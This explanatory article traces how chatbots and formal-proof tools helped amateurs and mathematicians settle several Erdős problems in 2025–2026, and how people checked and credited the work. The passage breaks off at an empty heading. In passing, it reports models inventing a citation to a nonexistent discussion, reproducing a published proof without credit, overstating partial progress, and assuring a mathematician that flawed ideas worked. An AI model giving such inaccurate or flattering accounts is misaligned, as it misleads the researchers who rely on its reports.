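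Sothanaphan also used ChatGPT to sharpen the theorem until its constants matched Pomerance's. The new idea was to count the carries caused by an incoming carry, as well as those a large digit forces by itself. For example, the number 5 in base 3 has only one large digit, but doubling it produces two carries. ChatGPT drafted this part, and Sothanaphan edited and checked it.

### In what sense was the solution autonomous?

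The table divides the work between people and software.

| Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Barreto and Price, who were trying batches of Erdős problems | – |
| Fixing the statement | Participants on Bloom's site | – |
| Prompting | Barreto and Price for the first proof; Barreto for the upgrade | – |
| Finding the mathematical ideas | Nobody, according to Barreto | GPT-5.2 Pro |
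| Correcting minor errors and writing the Lean proof | Barreto ran the tool | Aristotle |
| Simplifying the Lean proof | Alexeev ran the tool | Aristotle |
| Checking the proof | Sothanaphan checked the prose version by hand | Lean |
| Deciding whether it answered the question | Participants on the site | – |
| Searching the literature | KoishiChan and Tao; Pomerance later connected it with his own work | – |
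| Writing up | Sothanaphan | ChatGPT |
| Announcing the result and vouching for it | Barreto; Tao | – |

"Autonomous" is a fair description of how the proof came about. If Barreto's account is right, he told GPT-5.2 Pro what to prove but not how to prove it. The method wasn't apparent from the repaired statement either, which contains no reference to carries, random digits or setting n = 2m. Aristotle then handled the formal details, including the corrections, without a mathematician guiding each step.

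The word fits less well if it refers to the whole process of solving the problem listed on Bloom's site. The first proof was correct, but the statement it proved might not have been the one Erdős intended. People worked out what he had probably meant and decided that the proof didn't settle the problem. Barreto then went back to the model with the new version of the problem.

That human contribution may have mattered more here than it would for a harder problem. For most of the fifty years, the problem lacked a sensible formulation and someone who wanted to solve it. The mathematics seems to have been a lesser obstacle, since Pomerance saw a route to the result soon after people asked him about it.

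## How did people without research training get proofs from chatbots?

Barreto and Price reached Problem 728 by trying one problem after another, not through any special knowledge of factorials. They became friends in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server (an online chat group) for people interested in AI, and in December they started giving ChatGPT batches of Erdős problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that they picked the problems at random and used the free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage their "vibe mathing".

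These people's training varied a lot, though press stories often call them amateurs. Barreto was in the second year of a mathematics degree at Cambridge, and by April 2026 he expected to join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Neel Somani, whose prompts produced the solution to Problem 281, is a former quantitative researcher. Van Doorn had nearly finished a master's degree, and he took six months off work in 2024 to do mathematics.

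Price, who was 23 in April 2026, seems to have had the least training. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing. Castelvecchi (2026) writes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Price has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university. Both could be right, because Price lives in southwest England, and many people in Britain go to a "college" between 16 and 18.

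### From prompt to expert

Trying problems in batches made sense because nobody knew which ones were easy. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Barreto describes their trick of making a problem sound easier than it was as "gaslighting" the model. One guess is that this worked because a model that identifies a problem as open tends to explain why it is hard instead of attempting a proof.

Price then copied the answer into a new chat and asked the model to check it. The new chat didn't contain the reasoning behind the first answer, so the model had to check the proof as written. If it found an error, Price repeated the process until he had something that looked workable. Castelvecchi describes a similar process, in which Price and Barreto had ChatGPT find its own errors and try again until it reported that the proof looked correct.

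The number of prompts varied widely. Problem 1196 took one, while Price wrote on Bloom's site that his attempt at Problem 851 took more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

The loop can filter out bad proofs, but it can't establish that a proof is right. Castelvecchi notes that models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify his solutions. He relied on Barreto, who could read the proofs better and helped him find mathematicians willing to check them. Bloom complains that many others skip this last step and post long AI-written papers that nobody has read.

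Van Doorn, by contrast, had the training to follow a model's argument, so he could rework it. He told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers should mostly be credited to AI, because the ideas weren't his. But when a model gives him an idea, he tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalises it. He thinks his final proofs are simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

### Problem 281: a new proof of an old result

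In January 2026, Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, which Erdős and Graham had posed in 1980. The problem concerns congruence classes. A congruence class is the set of whole numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, called the modulus. For example, the class "1 mod 4" contains 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

The problem concerns infinite lists of moduli for which, however you choose one residue class for each modulus, the numbers left uncovered have density zero. The question is whether finitely many of the moduli are enough to cover nearly all the numbers. More exactly, for every ε > 0, is there a k such that the first k classes leave less than a share ε of the numbers uncovered, whichever classes you choose?

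The choice matters because classes can overlap. With the moduli 2 and 4, the even numbers and the class 1 mod 4 together leave a quarter of all numbers uncovered. If you choose the multiples of 4 instead of the class 1 mod 4, half are uncovered, because every multiple of 4 is already even.

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof starts from the assumption that the answer is no. Then there is some ε such that, for every k, some choice of the first k classes leaves at least a share ε uncovered. There are only finitely many ways to choose the first k classes, so a standard compactness argument gives a single infinite sequence of classes that leaves at least a share ε uncovered at every finite stage.

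This doesn't yet show that the whole infinite choice leaves at least ε uncovered, which would contradict the assumption. Suppose you cross out every whole number whose remainder is less than 2 when you divide by 6, less than 4 when you divide by 36, less than 8 when you divide by 216, and so on. The first step removes a third of the numbers, the second at most a ninth and the third at most a twenty-seventh, so more than half survive any finite number of steps. Yet you eventually cross out every number. For example, 5 survives the first two steps, but you cross it out at the third because its remainder on division by 216 is 5, which is less than 8.

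One online commenter gave the same prompt to another model, DeepSeek, and got a proof with the same mistake. The commenter showed both proofs to Claude Opus, which confirmed that they were equivalent. This shows how a second model can fail as a checker, since other readers found the error by hand.

GPT-5.2 Pro used ergodic theory, which studies how often a moving point visits a given region, to avoid the mistake. The moving point here is a consistent list of remainders, one for every modulus. If you pick such a list at random, the chance that it avoids the first k classes is at least ε for every k. The chance that it avoids all the classes is the limit of these chances as k grows, so it is also at least ε. The same reasoning can fail for densities.

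We now repeatedly add 1 to every remainder on the list. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, for almost every starting list, the share of steps at which the list avoids all the classes equals that chance. We pick one such starting list and shift each class back by the matching remainder. The shifted classes leave at least a share ε of the whole numbers uncovered. But by the problem's assumption, no choice of classes can do this, so the answer is yes.

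Tao checked the proof and recast it using the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality instead of the ergodic theorem. He wrote in the problem's thread that the absence of errors impressed him more than the method, since earlier models would almost certainly have made mistakes with the limits. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes him calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. He also thought a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory could have solved the problem. The people who had looked at it mainly knew other fields.

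KoishiChan, who had searched the literature for Problem 728, soon found that two old results give the answer. A theorem by Rogers that appeared in a 1966 book implies that the choice of classes that leaves the most numbers uncovered is the multiples of each modulus. In the example with 2 and 4, that choice left half the numbers uncovered. For the same choice, a 1936 theorem by Harold Davenport and Erdős implies that if almost every number is a multiple of some modulus on the infinite list, then the multiples of the first k moduli cover as close to all numbers as you like, once k is big enough. Since no other choice leaves more numbers uncovered, the same k works for every choice.

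Erdős had co-written half of the solution 44 years before he posed the problem. Tao thought Rogers's theorem was so obscure that apparently even Erdős didn't know it. Tao moved the AI solution to the part of the wiki for results with comparable earlier literature, but noted that the new proof was rather different from the old one. Somani's result has some value as a second proof, but it didn't solve an open problem.

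### Problem 1196: a method that specialists had missed

On Monday 13 April 2026, Price gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. He told Scientific American that he "didn't know what the problem was" and was just trying Erdős problems, as he sometimes did. The Decoder reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} isn't, because 6 divides 30. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers with exactly two prime factors. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n. The score of {6, 10, 15} is about 0.16. He proved in 1935 that the scores can't grow without limit, and later conjectured that the primes have the highest score, about 1.64. Lichtman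 proved this in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

Problem 1196 concerns the case where all the members are large. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, since the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors has a score close to 1 when k is large. Lichtman had proved the best result before April, with about 1.399 in place of 1.

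The proof uses chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in a chain divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If you choose a chain at random, the probabilities that it contains each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a way of building random chains so that each large number n appears with probability about 1/(n log n).

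*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier researchers had been using one such process without describing it that way. The process always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. It naturally fits a slightly different score, which depends on the largest prime factor of n. Tao (2026) explains in a blog post of the same title that a direct argument along these lines gives a bound of about 1.78. Lichtman's more elaborate version lowered this to 1.399, but proving the conjecture required a bound of 1.

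GPT-5.4 Pro used a process that divides by a randomly chosen factor. A number n goes to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. Here Λ is the von Mangoldt function, which equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. From 12, this gives three possible moves:

| Divide 12 by | New number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12, about 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12, about 44% |
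| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12, about 28% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ over the divisors of n add up to log n, a standard identity in number theory. The largest prime, 3, is still the most likely choice, but not the only one.

The paper also presents the proof as a flow, which is easier to picture. Suppose each number n passes a quantity 1/(n log n) down to its divisors in these proportions. The amount n receives from its multiples is almost exactly the same, and the discrepancies for all numbers from x upwards add up to at most a constant times 1/log x. Whatever flows through the primitive set must eventually drop below x, and none of it passes through the set twice. The total that drops below x differs from 1 by at most a constant times 1/log x. So the score is at most 1 plus an error of that size, which is a more precise bound than the conjectured one.

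### What the specialists had tried first

Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". According to press accounts, the wrong turn was restating the problem in terms of probability, but the AI proof is itself easiest to state that way. A discussion below Bloom's entry, *Erdős Problem #1196*, gives a better explanation.

Tao first suggested there that earlier researchers had gone wrong by moving the problem into a continuous setting. Another commenter objected that neither Erdős's 1935 argument nor later ones that built on it were continuous. Tao then revised his description to say that earlier arguments kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones used all of its prime factors.

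Lichtman agreed. His own proof about the primes used the second-largest prime factor, and he had long wanted to extend it to the k largest prime factors. But each extra prime made the calculation harder and led to an optimisation problem over a k-dimensional integral. The AI proof took all the prime factors into account without these calculations.

### How the raw proof became a paper

Price sent the output to Barreto, who realised that it was special and told experts. Lichtman described the raw output as "actually quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he nonetheless called the underlying argument a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof to make the idea clearer,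 and Castelvecchi reports that Barreto used software from the company Math, Inc. to verify it in Lean.

People and models then extended the method together. Tao conjectured that some weight close to 1/(n log n) would make the flow into each number exactly equal the flow out. George Lowther proved that such a weight exists, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula for it. These results made the argument cleaner.

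Alexeev and colleagues then used the method on other problems, with varying amounts of AI help:

- A second autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1217, another 1966 conjecture by the same three mathematicians, about long chains of divisors within a set.
- For a shorter proof that the primes have the highest score, people supplied the process for building chains and suggested two key lemmas, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest.
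- An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped to prove a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which compares primitive sets built from a restricted list of odd primes.

The human authors wrote and reviewed the final versions of all these proofs. Tao observed that AI had made finding and verifying the first proof extremely fast, but that relating it to past and future research was still slow and took expert attention. Price's prompt produced a correct proof in an afternoon, and the paper came out three weeks later.

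### How often did attempts succeed?

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database by Ivanisvili and Mars Seven, records successful and failed attempts to solve Erdős problems and open questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. Anyone can contribute an attempt made with one of the strongest models, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini Deep Think or Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the entries came from GPT-5.2 Pro.

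"Solved" in this database means only that the model produced a claimed solution. Separate labels record how readers judged it. "Accepted" means that somebody has verified the proof, with a citation. "Technicality" means that the proof answers the question as worded but not as intended, and "known" means that the output reproduces an existing result. Other labels mark a proof as incorrect, trivial, partial, plausible or not yet reviewed.

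Tao estimated the success rate of one to two percent from the database on 17 January 2026. GPT-5.2 had come out only the month before, so the figure mostly reflects a few weeks' work with one model. It is also rough, because Tao didn't explain which labels he counted as successes, and volunteers chose which attempts to submit.

Still, the rate helps explain why people worked in batches. If each problem has a 1.5 percent chance of success, someone who tries 50 has slightly better than even odds of solving at least one.

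It also shows why the last step, finding an expert, was so important. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 15 of the proofs are correct. If a second model approves all 15, but also 5 percent of the other 985, it passes about 49 wrong proofs, and roughly three-quarters of the "verified" solutions are wrong. The 5 percent is invented, and a real checker might do better or worse. But when correct proofs are this rare, even a fairly good checker lets through more wrong proofs than right ones.

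Newer figures aren't directly comparable with this one. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars a problem. The system was DeepMind's own agent, not a public chatbot, and it tried only problems already stated in Lean. The 3 percent in Adamczewski and Bloom's August test comes from deliberately hard problems, so the similar percentages don't mean that the models hadn't improved.

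### What did the prompter contribute?

There is good evidence that Price, who prompted the model on Problem 1196, contributed very little mathematics. According to Physics World, he gave the model only the problem statement. He didn't know the problem's history or suggest a method.

Other people could also get a proof from the same model. Tao had wondered whether Price's run was a lucky one among thousands. The summary Price shared of the model's reasoning made the result more puzzling. The model considered random chains early on, dropped them to look for counterexamples, and later returned to them, but the von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary. Tao asked if someone would rerun the model on the same problem and announce the experiment in advance so that failures would count too.

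Arb Research, a research consultancy, gave Tao ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, which it had asked not to search the internet. On a quick reading, Tao found that eight ended in a claimed proof, after 37 to 67 minutes. One of the two failed runs stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a technical fault.

Nearly all the runs used a random chain of divisors, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt process. Tao had earlier written that the AI was in some sense "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. But after reading the runs, he concluded that there were several natural ways to solve the problem and that researchers had settled on a less suitable one. The AI was asked not to search, but its access was not cut off, and Tao read the eight proofs quickly without fully checking them. Even so, it looks as if almost anyone with a subscription could have got this proof by asking.

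But nobody seems to have done so successfully until April 2026. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the laboratories, which had stronger models and were paying the list a lot of attention. That suggests persistence helped. Most attempts of this kind fail, but Price had kept trying problems for four months, long enough to put this question to a model that could answer it. He also knew someone who could recognise a good answer.

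It is harder to argue that he chose the problem well, since he said he didn't know what it was. The same argument is harder to assess for Somani, because Problem 281 has no comparable set of reruns. Somani chose the problem and prompted the model, and the proof was correct, but judging its significance required KoishiChan's knowledge of the literature.

Price's ignorance of the subject may have helped. Lichtman, who knew the problem as well as anyone, had occasionally asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about his own approach, which used a k-dimensional integral. He reports mixed results, and only for small k. Price just asked the question, which left the model free to try a different approach.

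## How did mathematicians share the work with the models?

Price typed in a problem and left the approach to the model. Mathematicians who used AI on Bloom's list in late 2025 usually gave the model a smaller job, such as finding a reference, suggesting a way past an obstacle or proving one missing step. Four problems from October to December 2025 show how they divided the work. The work of early 2026 grew out of these methods.

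### Problem 339 and the search for old solutions

Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper of problems by Erdős and Graham. A set A of whole numbers is an additive basis of order r if every large enough number is the sum of at most r members of A. For example, the squares are a basis of order 4 because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members of A, such as 30 = 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 for the squares, always include at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, once N is large.

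Readers of Bloom's site had discussed the problem without finding a solution. About 700 later works cite the Erdős–Graham paper, and it would have taken a person a very long time to check which of them dealt with this question. In October 2025 Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and its first answer cited a published solution.

Sawhney and Sellke then did the same for every problem marked open. The prompt was always a link or screenshot with an instruction to search the internet for a solution or significant partial progress, even though the site called the problem open. They typed some queries into ChatGPT and sent others automatically, many at a time, with GPT-5 also filtering the replies. They had access to internal OpenAI tools but expected ordinary ChatGPT to give similar results on any single problem.

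Bubeck and colleagues list previously published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and noteworthy partial results on ten more. One of the ten solutions covers only the second half of a two-part problem. Counts that give eleven partial results apparently include Problem 1041, where the search led only to the correction of a misprint. An OpenAI executive first announced the published solutions as if GPT-5 had solved the problems.

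Checking the replies sometimes took expertise, though writing the prompt did not. Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and easy to verify by hand. They saw no invented papers, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

Problem 515 took more care. It asks about the integrals of negative powers of |f| along a path to infinity, where f is an entire function (a function of a complex variable that is smooth everywhere) and not a polynomial. GPT-5 found a paper that proves a more general theorem without mentioning Erdős or his question. The theorem is about subharmonic functions, whose average on any circle is at least their value at the centre. The logarithm of |f| is such a function, except that it drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero. Definitions of "subharmonic" differ, and the theorem answers Erdős's question only if the paper's definition allows such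 points. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to confirm that it does, and GPT-5 helped by pointing out the relevant passages.

Language was the obstacle in Problem 1043. Erdős and two colleagues had asked whether a certain kind of region in the plane always has a projection onto some line of length at most 2. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. His answer was a brief remark between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper did not mention it. Most of the work behind the remark was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs in that paper, and Sawhney and Sellke then checked them.

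The same model could also give a published proof without citing its source. Bubeck and colleagues include the experience of Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan as a cautionary tale. The two had wondered for years about the smallest number of checks that a certain error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 first argued for the wrong answer and cited an online discussion that had never taken place. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction themselves. They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same bound, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new chat whether it knew anything about the question, it cited Alon's paper.

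An expert who asks a model for a proof but not for an earlier source can be misled about whether the result is new. Bloom and Tao soon began to post literature searches that had found nothing, as weak evidence that a problem was open. Barreto either didn't search the literature or searched it badly before he announced his proof of Problem 333 at Christmas.

### Problem 848: one idea from GPT-5

Problem 848 was open when Sawhney and Sellke started working on it. Erdős had asked in 1992 how large a set of whole numbers up to N can be if ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for every a and b in the set, including a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 have this property. For example, 7 × 7 + 1 is 50 and 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, both multiples of 25. These numbers make up 4 percent of all whole numbers, as do those with remainder 18, which also have the property. Erdős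 wanted to know whether any set could be larger than these when N is large.

Commenters on Bloom's site had begun work on the problem. Van Doorn looked at the case a = b, in which the square of some prime p must divide a² + 1. Only primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, can do this, and each allows only a fraction 2/p² of the numbers. Together they allow about 10.5 percent, so no set can be larger than that. Stijn Cambie, another regular commenter, suggested how this bound might be improved, and Desmond Weisenberg also contributed.

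Sawhney based his prompt on Cambie's comment. He told GPT-5 Pro that the usual bound counted some numbers too generously, and that a "stability-style analysis" should help. Such an analysis shows that any set nearly as large as the best one must closely resemble it. He then asked for a proof along those lines.

After 21 minutes the model returned a more specific idea. The 10.5 percent bound used only the pairs with a = b. If the set contains even one "unexpected" number b, outside the two good classes, then ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime for every other member a, which rules out most of the rest.

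For example, b = 70 can be in a set because 70² + 1 = 4,901 = 29 × 13². The number 7 can't be in the same set, since 70 × 7 + 1 = 491 is prime, but 32 can, since 70 × 32 + 1 = 2,241 is a multiple of 9. If a is in one of the good classes, 25 never divides 70a + 1, so a can be in a set with 70 only if the square of a prime other than 5 divides 70a + 1. At most about 16 percent of the numbers in the two good classes meet this condition.

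For a general unexpected number, this idea lowers the bound from 10.5 to about 5.5 percent. GPT-5's attempt to lower it to 4 percent contained numerous errors. The finished proof first deals with even unexpected numbers, like 70. Then ab + 1 is always odd, so it is never divisible by 4, and the bound falls to about 3.8 percent. A set containing such a number is therefore smaller than Erdős's example, which achieves 4 percent. Similar cases rule out odd unexpected numbers and show that mixing the two good classes doesn't help. Sawhney's first version needed many more cases, involving remainders on division by 169 and 289. Distinguishing between even and odd numbers made most of them unnecessary.

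Sawhney and Sellke describe the result as a key step by GPT-5 "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". That seems fair, though the human and model contributions are hard to separate exactly. Sawhney asked for a stability argument in his prompt, so the model didn't choose that strategy. But his prompt focused on getting more out of the condition on single numbers, and the model instead used the condition on pairs, which made the proof work.

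Sawhney also had to recognize that the idea in GPT-5's reply was sound even though the calculations after it were wrong. Asking a new chat to look for mistakes, as Price did, might have found the errors, but it could just as easily have led Sawhney to discard the whole answer. He and Sellke observe that models often miss obvious examples that block a method and are too confident in standard techniques. They suspect this is because mathematicians rarely write down why an approach fails.

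### Problem 367 as a relay

Two mathematicians and a specialist in formalization took turns working on Problem 367 in November 2025. The problem concerns the "2-full part" of a number, which is what remains after you remove every prime that divides it exactly once. For example, 50 is 2 × 5², so its 2-full part is 25. Erdős wanted to know how large the product of the 2-full parts of k consecutive numbers, starting from n, can be. According to primereboot's *Problem #367*, a copy of Bloom's entry, he asked whether the product is always at most n² times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, and then whether it is even at most a constant times n².

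The second bound holds trivially for one or two consecutive numbers, but with three the product can be larger. For example, the 2-full parts of 48, 49 and 50 are 16, 49 and 25, and their product is 19,600, about 8.5 times 48². This triple comes from the solution x = 7, y = 5 of the equation x² + 1 = 2y². For any whole-number solution, the 2-full part of x² is x² itself, and that of x² + 1 is y², about half as large. The product of these two parts is already roughly n²/2. If you can also choose solutions for which x² − 1 has a larger and larger 2-full part, the product of all three will eventually exceed any constant times n².

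Van Doorn found an argument that the product of three consecutive 2-full parts is at least a constant times n² log n for infinitely many n. This answers Erdős's second question with a no but leaves the first open. His argument depended on an identity he hadn't proved.

dwohnitmok, in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, quotes Tao's account of what happened next. Tao gave the problem to Gemini Deep Think, which in about ten minutes proved the identity and confirmed the rest of the argument. He then spent about half an hour turning the proof into a more elementary one by hand, and posted that version on the site. Alexeev used Aristotle to write it in Lean, which took two to three hours. He typed the final statement himself, so that the software couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

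Van Doorn supplied the main idea, and Gemini handled a well-defined step that any reader could recognise as finished. Timothy Gowers found requests of this kind useful in his own research that autumn, as he explains in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. He asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, which he needed for a proof about convergence. It replied in 22 seconds with a proof based on a lemma he had never heard of. He looked up the lemma, confirmed that it existed, and estimated that he had saved one to three hours. A research student then pointed out that the condition in his question was too strong to be useful. When Gowers asked about the weaker condition he actually needed, GPT-5 quickly replied that the set was not compact and gave a supposed counterexample. He believed this until he was writing his account, when he began to doubt it because the functions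 in the example don't all stay below a single bound of the kind he needed.

Gowers had less luck with vaguer questions. If he gave the model only the outline of an idea, he would get back an assurance that the idea worked, with details that failed on inspection. He had not yet seen a model make a decisive contribution to his work.

About six weeks after Problem 367, work on Problem 728 followed much the same order. The biggest difference was that GPT-5.2 Pro did the first part, which van Doorn had done in November.

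### Problem 1026 and the coin game

Erdős worded Problem 1026 so loosely in 1975 that it wasn't clear what would count as an answer. He asked for the largest sum you can get from a sequence of numbers by picking out terms that only rise or only fall. For any given sequence, a computer can find this sum by trying all the choices. When the problem appeared on Bloom's site in September 2025, Weisenberg proposed a definite version, which was to find what share of the total you can always get. Tao's December 2025 blog post, *The story of Erdős problem #1026*, presents this version as a game.

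Alice divides her coins into n piles in a row. Bob may take any piles he likes, as long as their sizes, read from left to right, never go down or never go up. The problem is to find c(n), the largest share of the coins he can be sure of getting. With one or two piles, he takes everything. With three, he can always take the two largest, so he gets at least two-thirds. Alice can hold him close to that. If she splits 100 coins into piles of 33, 34 and 33, Bob can't take all three, and his best choice gives him 67.

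With four piles, Bob's share drops to about half. If Alice divides 1,000 coins into piles of 249, 248, 252 and 251, in that order, no three piles go steadily up or down, so the most Bob can take is 252 + 251 = 503. Cambie noticed that the same method works for any square number of piles. Alice makes k² nearly equal piles and arranges them so that Bob can never take more than k piles, leaving him about 1/k of the coins. Cambie worked out c(n) for up to nine piles and conjectured that Bob can always get at least 1/k of the coins from k² piles. Van Doorn used an older theorem to show that Bob can get at least about 70 percent of that share.

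Nobody got further until 7 December, when Alexeev was running Aristotle through the Erdős problems and it produced a Lean proof of Cambie's conjecture without a person suggesting the method. The proof turned the game into a question about packing rectangles.

Each pile is represented by a square whose side length is the number of coins in the pile. The x-coordinate of the square's top right corner is the most coins Bob could have by taking piles that never get smaller and end with this one. The y-coordinate is the most he could have by taking piles that never get larger and end with this one. For Alice's piles of 33, 34 and 33, the corners are at (33, 33), (67, 34) and (66, 67).

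The squares never overlap. If a later pile is at least as large as an earlier one, Bob can add it to any rising selection that ends with the earlier pile, so the later pile's square lies entirely to the right of the earlier pile's square. If the later pile is smaller, he can add it to any falling selection that ends with the earlier pile, so its square lies entirely above. No coordinate exceeds the largest total Bob can get, so all the squares fit into one square with that total as its side. In the example, the three squares fit into a square of side 67.

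Cambie's conjecture now follows from comparing the areas. Four piles totaling 1,000 coins give four squares with a total area of at least 4 × 250² = 250,000. The big square must have at least that area, so its side is at least 500, and Bob can get half the coins. For n piles, the same calculation gives him at least 1/√n of the coins, which is 1/k when n = k².

Within an hour KoishiChan had another proof, using a classical theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres about rising and falling sequences. People then looked for earlier work. AI search tools found nothing, but an ordinary Google Scholar search found a 2016 paper by Jonathan Tidor, Victor Wang and Ben Yang that contained the result. Aristotle had found a valid proof of a known result, as the models did several times the following month.

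The values between the square numbers remained. For six piles, area guarantees Bob about 41 percent, but the true figure is 3/7, or about 43 percent. Tao used AlphaEvolve to search for good ways for Alice to divide her coins. After about an hour it had candidates for up to 16 piles, with scores that looked like rounded fractions. Tao wrote the fractions in several different ways until he could see a pattern. Alexeev then found a single formula for it:

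c(k² + 2a + 1) = k/(k² + a), for any whole number a from −k to k.

For six piles, k = 3 and a = −2, which gives 3/7. Alexeev also found a general way for Alice to divide the coins so that Bob gets no more than this share. The remaining step was to prove that Bob can always get that much.

Lawrence Wu, another participant, connected this with a different Erdős problem, number 106, about the maximum total side length of n squares packed inside a given square. He then ran an AI literature search, which this time found a 2024 paper by Jineon Baek, Junnosuke Koizumi and Takahiro Ueoro on packings in which the small squares' sides are parallel to the big square's, as in the coin game. Their theorem, combined with an older argument by Iwan Praton, gave the missing bound.

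No one person or program can take credit for this solution. Software produced the first proof for square numbers and the numerical data, and found the reference that completed the argument. People asked a sensible question, made the original conjecture, and supplied the formula and the link between the two problems. Wu's search succeeded because he already knew what kind of theorem he wanted. The earlier search had started from the coin problem and missed the 2016 paper.

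Tao told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI became useful for many different tasks in 2025. He compared the combined effort to digging a tunnel, with one person bringing a shovel and another a pickax. He also admitted that the effort involves a lot of trial and error.

### What did expertise add?

Van Doorn contributed to three of these four problems, and each time others built on his mathematics, with or without a model. He had taken his six months off in 2024 partly because he saw how quickly the models were improving. He wanted to finish some projects while he was still better at mathematics than they were, so that the results would be his own.

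By August 2026 he had largely swapped roles with the software, and he often worked by digesting, simplifying and generalising its ideas. He told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't "hold a candle" to current AI systems. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and wouldn't hire a machine to play it better. He used to struggle with problems alone in his room, but now people write to ask if he wants to work on an idea with them.

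Simplifying or generalising a proof yourself has a practical advantage over asking a second model to approve it. You have to work out what each step is for and which assumptions the proof actually uses, so you are likely to notice a step that does nothing or doesn't follow. Tao did something similar in his half hour on Problem 367, as did Lichtman and Tao when they shortened GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for Problem 1196.

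People without that training could do some of the same work. Anyone could have sent GPT-5 Pro the screenshot of Problem 339 or run Aristotle on a list of statements already in Lean. They would have found it much harder to find the usable idea in GPT-5's faulty answer on Problem 848, or to see that a game with coins was related to a theorem about squares. They could also have found the paper for Problem 515 without realising that a definition in it needed checking.

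It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from expertise and how much from the models of the time. Sawhney used GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025, when it could find an idea but not finish the proof. Six months later, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a harder problem and got a complete proof. A later model might well have solved Problem 848 without the hints from Cambie and van Doorn, but this would be hard to test now because the solution is public and any new model may have learned it. Better models have done less to replace the mathematicians' work after a proof is found. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture in Problem 1196, but Price still needed other people to recognise and interpret the proof.

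## What did Terence Tao solve with AI, and what else did he do?

Tao appears in nearly every story so far, usually because he checked, simplified or explained work that other people had started with their models, so it is easy to give him too much credit. According to a February 2026 report, Tao solved an open problem with an experimental AI, but nothing he is known to have announced that month matches this claim.

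An incomplete archive of Tao's posts on Mastodon, a social network, contains no such claim for February. Scientific American, in its article of 12 February, described him as the person who started the AI contributions wiki, not as someone who had solved a problem. The dated record is short:

- January 2026: Tao announces that AI has solved Problem 728. Barreto and Price had obtained the proof.
- 3 February: he links to a gallery of AlphaEvolve experiments, some of them his own, and says that the full public release is still a few months away.
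- 11 February: he writes that the site has marked nearly 50 more problems as solved, and doesn't claim any of them for himself.
- 23 March: he publishes a paper that answers a question by Erdős and Paul Turán. He had used AlphaEvolve and ChatGPT for part of it.

The January announcement could have caused the confusion. The Decoder's headline began "Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem", and a careless reader could think Tao had cracked it. The March paper fits the February report's description better, since it is his own work and most people couldn't yet use AlphaEvolve. But it came out after the report, which remains unconfirmed, and Tao doesn't say when he ran the experiments.

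### What the March paper proves

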